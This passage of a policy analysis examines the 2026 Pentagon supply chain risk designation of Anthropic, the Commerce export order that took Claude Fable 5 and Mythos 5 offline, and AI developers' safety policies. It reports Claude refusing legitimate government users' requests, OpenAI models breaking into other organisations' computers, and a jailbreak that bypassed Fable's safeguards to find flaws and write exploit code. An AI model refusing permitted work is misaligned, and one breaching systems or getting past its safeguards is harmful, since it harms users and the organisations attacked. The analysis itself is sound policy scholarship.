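The first of his two objections is the stronger one coming from a company, because it is a manufacturer's warning about what its product can safely do, the kind of information the FAA needed from Boeing. The second is mainly a judgment that surveillance law is out of date, and an AI developer has no special claim to make that judgment for the country. It is also partly technical, since Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

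The Pentagon's complaint about a veto had some basis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Few armed forces would accept having to make such a call in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

During the negotiations, an Anthropic executive added to the mistrust by questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the executive's questioning made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation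 that the company had no objection to the contractor's use of Claude.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Both let him exclude a supplier whose products create a "supply chain risk", but they define that risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
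| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
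| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27) | Upheld 2 to 1 (September 25) |

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under section 4713 and allowed suppliers 60 days to petition. Anthropic therefore could not bring its whole case before Lin. It challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement in her court. On the same day, it petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the section 4713 designation.

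### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from enforcing the three measures before her. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Lin's final ruling on August 27 went against the government on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, not "overt, public positions regarding contract terms", and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms.

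She also found that the government's technical case had largely failed. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that the company might hide a flaw in a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

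The procedure was also poor. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent identical letters to six committees without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for more information. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

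Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level rose. Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, since by April they were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying.

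The judge rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict.

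On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. In the example Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

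The majority read "manipulate" to cover any change that could deny the Pentagon a function it wants, whatever the motive. According to Bot Mutiny, Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He considered it irrelevant that Anthropic can't access a deployed model, because the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever.

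Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and refused in June to reverse its decision. On free speech, he agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints that passage. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's views throughout 2024 and 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the contract term.

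Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it should mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had not meant the statute to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Because she decided the case on the statute, she did not address the free speech claim.

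The majority is more persuasive about who can pose a risk, because Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person". That change is weaker evidence of what counts as manipulation. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading a secretary could probably designate any of them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Congress's statements about the law describe different threats from the one the court found.

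### Can both rulings stand?

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Hegseth lost under that older law and won under the newer one on much the same facts.

Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Katsas argued that the Pentagon could not have been punishing Anthropic's advocacy because it had tolerated that advocacy for years. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated the usage restrictions for just as long. Two things had changed by February. Anthropic had refused a term that Hegseth now wanted in every contract, and the two sides were arguing about it in public. The refusal seems enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain an order to agencies with no military role or a ban on contractors'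 unrelated business with Anthropic. Those measures were before Lin but not the D.C. Circuit, so each court may have been right about most of what it reviewed.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians have supported the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request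 when he wrote on November 20. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force while the request is pending.

### What the law says about the two uses

Neither court decided whether the military should use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, and nobody had asked them to. Even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the Pentagon can still buy a model from a developer that accepts its terms. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement.

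An "any lawful use" clause prohibits only what the law already prohibits. No federal statute banned autonomous weapons when the dispute began. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The most specific US rules were in a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

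The Pentagon wrote that directive and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires it only to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change. A use that violates the directive but does not break any statute may still count as lawful under a contract, so the clause would not necessarily hold the Pentagon to its own policy.

Policy also needs people to carry it out. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled three of its ten authorized positions for responsible AI work.

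More law governs surveillance. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and a 1978 statute generally requires a court order to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Neither was written for software that can combine millions of people's location records, purchases and public posts. Agencies can buy much of that data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought smartphone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to use it. Amodei's concern that the law is outdated was therefore reasonable, even if a company is the wrong body to update it.

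### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The Pentagon's supporters think a supplier's limits are undemocratic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or condition important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. After the April order, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, likewise said that "operational control" belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

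The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepts part of this, since nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. But he also defends a company's right to decide whom it sells to and on what terms. He argues that Anthropic can keep its limits and lose the contract, and the Pentagon can find another supplier, but neither should be able to force the other into a deal.

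He tests that answer on a case where many of Anthropic's supporters would have different sympathies. Suppose a future president wanted to use xAI's models to process asylum claims and xAI refused. That president should be free to drop xAI. By the same principle, the Pentagon can drop Anthropic, but that doesn't justify punishing Anthropic's other customers for dealing with it.

One developer's refusal to sell can't block a military use if other suppliers will agree to it. Refusal would come closer to a veto if only two or three developers could make a capable enough model and all of them refused. The government would then have a stronger case for compelling a sale, but also a strong reason to ask why every expert supplier had declined. Hegseth was far from that situation in February 2026. He told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns.

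Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic's limits can't protect the public because the government will buy an unrestricted model elsewhere. He wants Congress to set the rules, because only legislation would outlast a change of supplier or president. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, what developers must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon must disclose about their use. Others would go further and have Congress approve major government AI deployments in advance.

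One objection is that Congress would write worse rules than either party to the contract would. Congress moves slowly, much of the relevant information is classified, and a majority might permit both uses. Rozenshtein could accept a permissive law, because his argument is about who should decide. He also doesn't think the answers are obvious, since autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some situations and intelligence agencies may need AI to analyse public information.

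The harder problem is getting Congress to act. A president who prefers the current freedom can veto any bill that limits it.

### What Congress has done

Congress has the power to limit how the military uses AI, because the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces. It already regulates military purchasing in detail, and it has turned executive policy into law before. In 2015 it used the annual defence bill to bind every agency to the Army's limits on interrogation, which until then had applied outside the military only through a presidential order.

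Congress has mostly asked for information about military AI. Besides the 2023 requirement to report changes in the directive, the defence act passed in December 2024 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The same act includes a statement of policy, limited to nuclear weapons, that AI should not weaken the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use them. A 2023 bill would have barred funding for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

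On surveillance, the House voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying Americans' personal data without a court order. The Senate never voted on the bill. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, Congress had set no substantive rules about which AI applications the military may pursue, though it can do so every year in the defence bill.

### The four questions

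Congress had the power to permit or forbid both uses. The president and the Pentagon could decide how the military uses AI, within any limits Congress had set. Anthropic could decide only what to sell.

The institutions in most of the other cases tried to avoid a decision, but the Pentagon and Anthropic each made one and fought over whose would prevail. Congress had the broadest power but left the matter to the Pentagon without saying what it should allow. This was not principled deference, because although the Pentagon had the power and the information, it had no duty to settle either question publicly or permanently.

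The courts did not pass the buck, since they ruled on the designations, as they had to, and nobody had brought them a case about a particular weapon or surveillance programme. Such a case would be hard to bring, because people who fear secret surveillance usually can't prove that it has affected them, as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* found.

The Pentagon can use other developers' models for any lawful purpose. Hegseth chose that arrangement in a January 9 memo, seven weeks before most Americans had reason to hear of it.

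## The 2026 order withdrawing two Anthropic models and the unpublished review framework

In June 2026, three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep its two newest models from foreigners. Anthropic took them offline for everyone. Congress had never set up a system for approving AI models, and Commerce used export law instead without waiting for anyone else to decide.

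### Executive Order 14409

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design the review framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would answer, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive early access.

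In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that cooperated fully could wait much longer than a month before selling to the public.

Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft in May. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS. The draft allowed a review of up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

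Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reported. But under section 3(c) of the signed order, nothing in the part on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. Section 3(c) does not remove any agency's existing powers, and section 5 preserves them, including Commerce's control over exports.

### The letter of June 12

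Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave Mythos to a small group of partners for defensive security work and released Fable to the public with much stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

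The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and the requirement would last until a later letter changed or withdrew it. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that later sued the government for records.

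Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which drew on a copy of his letter seen by Reuters. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why he thought the restrictions were necessary.

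The letter left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so the company shut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. They had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

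The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the company's. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and previously known. The company later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

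Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular technique, because it named the models it had tested and the government published no evidence. Its argument is weaker on the risk of further bypasses. Fable's safeguards keep Mythos's abilities from the public, and Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of those abilities. An official who saw one bypass three days after the launch could reasonably have worried that more would follow. But that worry doesn't explain why the letter also covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards and which the public couldn't use.

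It is also unclear who judged the danger. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified to a House committee about the letter. A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's centre for testing AI, according to S&P Global (2026).

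Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an evaluation that justified a worldwide ban, though the researchers may have reached this view only in the two weeks after the letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release beforehand.

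Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. On June 26, Lutnick let the company restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for testing and research.

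### Is remote use an export?

Commerce's power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act's regulations, BIS usually lists the items it controls, and companies check whether theirs are on the list. Because BIS had rescinded the Biden administration's rule on model weights, Commerce had no ready category for Fable, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

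BIS can avoid the need for a list by sending an *"is informed" letter*, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The public has no chance to comment, and Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, don't have to sign off either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never used one this broadly.

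The regulation Lutnick cited applies to military intelligence users from countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. His letter covered all foreign nationals, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve even civilians in Canada. Lutnick also cited a broader provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Even with that provision, there has to be an export. Sending the weights abroad would clearly count. Under the *deemed-export* rule, so does releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights, but it fits ordinary users much less well because they receive only answers to their prompts, never the weights.

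The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this exchange is probably not a "release". In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology doesn't count as one, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the chance that a foreign company might *distil* Fable, by training its own model on Fable's answers, shouldn't make every answer a release.

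Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better theory. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and such items include some software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build this software might qualify as technology, and the user would clearly have received it. But this theory covers only dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

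In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein treats the vote as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use. The vote does show that many House members read the law that way, but one chamber's vote can't settle what a 2018 statute means, just as failed climate bills couldn't settle the meaning of the Clean Air Act.

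The order looks defensible as applied to the models' weights but doubtful as applied to ordinary use. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company accused the government of exceeding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

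Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force, unless the government is likely to issue a similar one. An agency that acts quickly and then withdraws its order can therefore keep a doubtful power without having to defend it in court.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. It had already shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. OpenAI described the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were about 20 companies and that the government had approved them. If so, OpenAI was much closer to asking permission than to sharing the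 names as a courtesy.

The request followed concerns from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which relays reporting by The Information. The administration reportedly believed a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

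OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary. No public order required it, and the framework Trump had asked for didn't exist yet. But Commerce had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, so it is hard to know how free OpenAI's executives felt to refuse.

The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general and not only about Anthropic. But Rozenshtein had reported that the government had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic. If Sacks was right that Anthropic had first refused a request, that would explain why it got an order and OpenAI only a request.

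### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on July 31, a day before the deadline. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that they presented it at the White House on August 4 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026).

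The public knows about the framework's contents only from people who attended or heard about the briefings. They say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers are to submit a version close to the one they plan to release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs every access, and even the developer's employees have limited use of it. If these accounts are accurate, the framework addresses a danger that most earlier proposals missed, which is that a company may use a powerful model internally before anyone outside has tested it.

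The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. The exclusion spares companies that release open models the delay of a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding open models.

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the review. On September 1, it sued the two White House offices, Commerce and the Treasury. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive now chooses, without oversight from Congress or the public, who may release and use these models. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret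 US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little.

On October 30 the government identified 30 more records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list. One record is the seven-page framework itself. Another, a draft executive order from May 24, is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority. The other 28 are emails and one letter to AI developers, dated from June 25 to September 17, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release.

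The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage". In August an unnamed White House official had given Axios a different reason, saying the White House was not "going to broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Either the official was wrong or imprecise, or somebody classified the framework after companies had seen it.

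### Which officials decide

The published record names officials for some of the decisions but not for the most important one.

| Decision | Who makes it, as far as the record shows |
|---|---|
| Whether a model is covered | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| Which partners get early access | Apparently the Office of the National Cyber Director, which receives developers' customer lists |
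| Whether a reviewed model is safe to release | Several administration officials, whose names and criteria are not public |
| Whether to require an export licence | The Commerce secretary, acting through BIS |

Nolan reported that no single agency runs the review, which makes Thompson's problem of many hands more likely. If a reviewed model later helped someone attack a hospital's computers, each office could say that another had judged the risk. The framework may well assign responsibility for that judgment to somebody, but the public can't check because the framework is unpublished.

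### Is this de facto licensing?

*De facto licensing* means that the government controls model releases in practice, though no statute requires a licence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the phrase in August and predicted that the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. In October, Conner (2026) also treated the framework as a licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

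The administration maintains that review is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the order supports that claim. The White House has also denied that it was overseeing AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

Kessler's testimony undercuts that account. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that any developer tempted to ignore the order's pathway now knows the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. A company can still decline a review, but because Kessler enforces export law, it has to expect consequences.

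The evidence supports some parts of the claim better than others. From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic literally needed a licence to serve foreigners. The 28 withheld messages show that officials have since cleared the partners who may use a model early, so the phrase also fairly describes early access. They don't show that a developer needs permission for the public release that follows, or that officials have ever refused it. For that step, the claim depends on Kessler's threat. If developers really can avoid review by publishing a model's weights, the system also has a large gap, because that is the one kind of release nobody can reverse.

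### Was there time for anything slower?

Commerce can argue that it had no time for an ordinary process. If Amazon's technique had unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, attackers could have used them that weekend. Writing a rule with public comment takes months, and Congress had passed no law for such a case. The controls lasted 18 days, so a mistake would have done limited harm. They still hurt Anthropic and its customers, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that they also hurt allies abroad whose cyber defences relied on Mythos.

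This is a reasonable defence of a temporary order, though a weaker one if officials had already tested and approved Fable. It does not justify keeping the reasons secret once the emergency had passed, and it does not apply to the framework, which officials spent two months writing.

They have good reason to keep some of it secret. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold. But an attacker would learn nothing useful from the name of the official who decides, the deadline for a decision or the procedure for challenging one.

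Members of both parties raised this problem with Kessler. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". That may be true, but publishing rules need not mean more regulation, since a published rule can be shorter and less burdensome than a secret one.

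Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several members of Congress have since proposed bills to give the review a basis in statute.

### The four questions

Congress had the power to decide whether developers need approval to release a frontier model. The Commerce Department had power over exports, which probably extended to the models' weights but may not have extended to ordinary use of the models. Until a body with such power intervened, Anthropic could decide whether to release its models.

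Commerce used its power instead of referring the question to anyone else, which is the opposite of buck-passing. The order shows that an agency can act within days under an old statute, even when its legal authority is uncertain. Commerce could do this partly because export law exempts it from the public comment and most of the judicial review that other agencies face.

No law required Lutnick to act, and none requires the officials who now review models to reach a decision. Section 5 of the executive order also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days couldn't sue to enforce the deadline. It could release its model anyway, but it would risk a letter from BIS.

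For 18 days in June, nobody outside the government and Anthropic could use Fable, because Lutnick had barred foreigners from using it and Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Since August, developers of the most capable closed models have been able to submit them for a review whose rules the public can't read. The president and his officials chose that arrangement, and Congress has neither approved nor stopped it.

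## AI developers' safety policies and their requests that government set the pace

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking that the government have the legal power to block dangerous AI models. Two days later, the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models. Developers can already block their own models, and their safety policies describe when they would do so. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed a statement that no company would slow down alone, and asked governments to help set a pace for everyone.

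### Who can stop a release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the company's periodic *risk reports* and decide whether its development and release plans can go ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who oversees the policy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, are normally told afterwards. They must approve a report themselves only if a major part of the case for going ahead is *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

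The trust also has indirect power because it elects a majority of the board, which could replace the chief executive. Its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. Since April it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026). The seven co-founders would control the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. Fortune reported in October that under the company's plan to go public, a single share held through the founders' own company would carry 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders who thought Anthropic too cautious or too reckless could not outvote them.

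The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also leaves the decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI added a stronger check when it restructured in October 2025. Because a non-profit controls the company, it needed to avoid objections from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. OpenAI promised them that the non-profit board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. It also promised that the for-profit company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety questions.

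| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Who else must approve | Board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, or the Safety and Security Committee |
| Who chooses the directors | The trust elects a majority | The non-profit appoints the for-profit company's board |
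| Public officials with a say in the structure | None named in the policy | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |

OpenAI's committee has clearer power to stop a release than Anthropic's trust does, but the trust is more separate from management. Most members of OpenAI's non-profit board also sat on the for-profit board when the new structure began.

Neither arrangement guarantees that a warning will reach the people who could act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed safety concerns from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Power over releases would not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because one of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

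The companies also judge whether they have crossed their own thresholds. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the breach might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the breach reached that level. California can now penalise a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but Anthropic addresses that law's requirements in a separate document, and its scaling policy remains voluntary.

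### How the promises came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's first scaling policy, in September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

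Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

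Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, by which it means models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
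- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race against rivals whose precautions are weak or unknown. Anthropic is still free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

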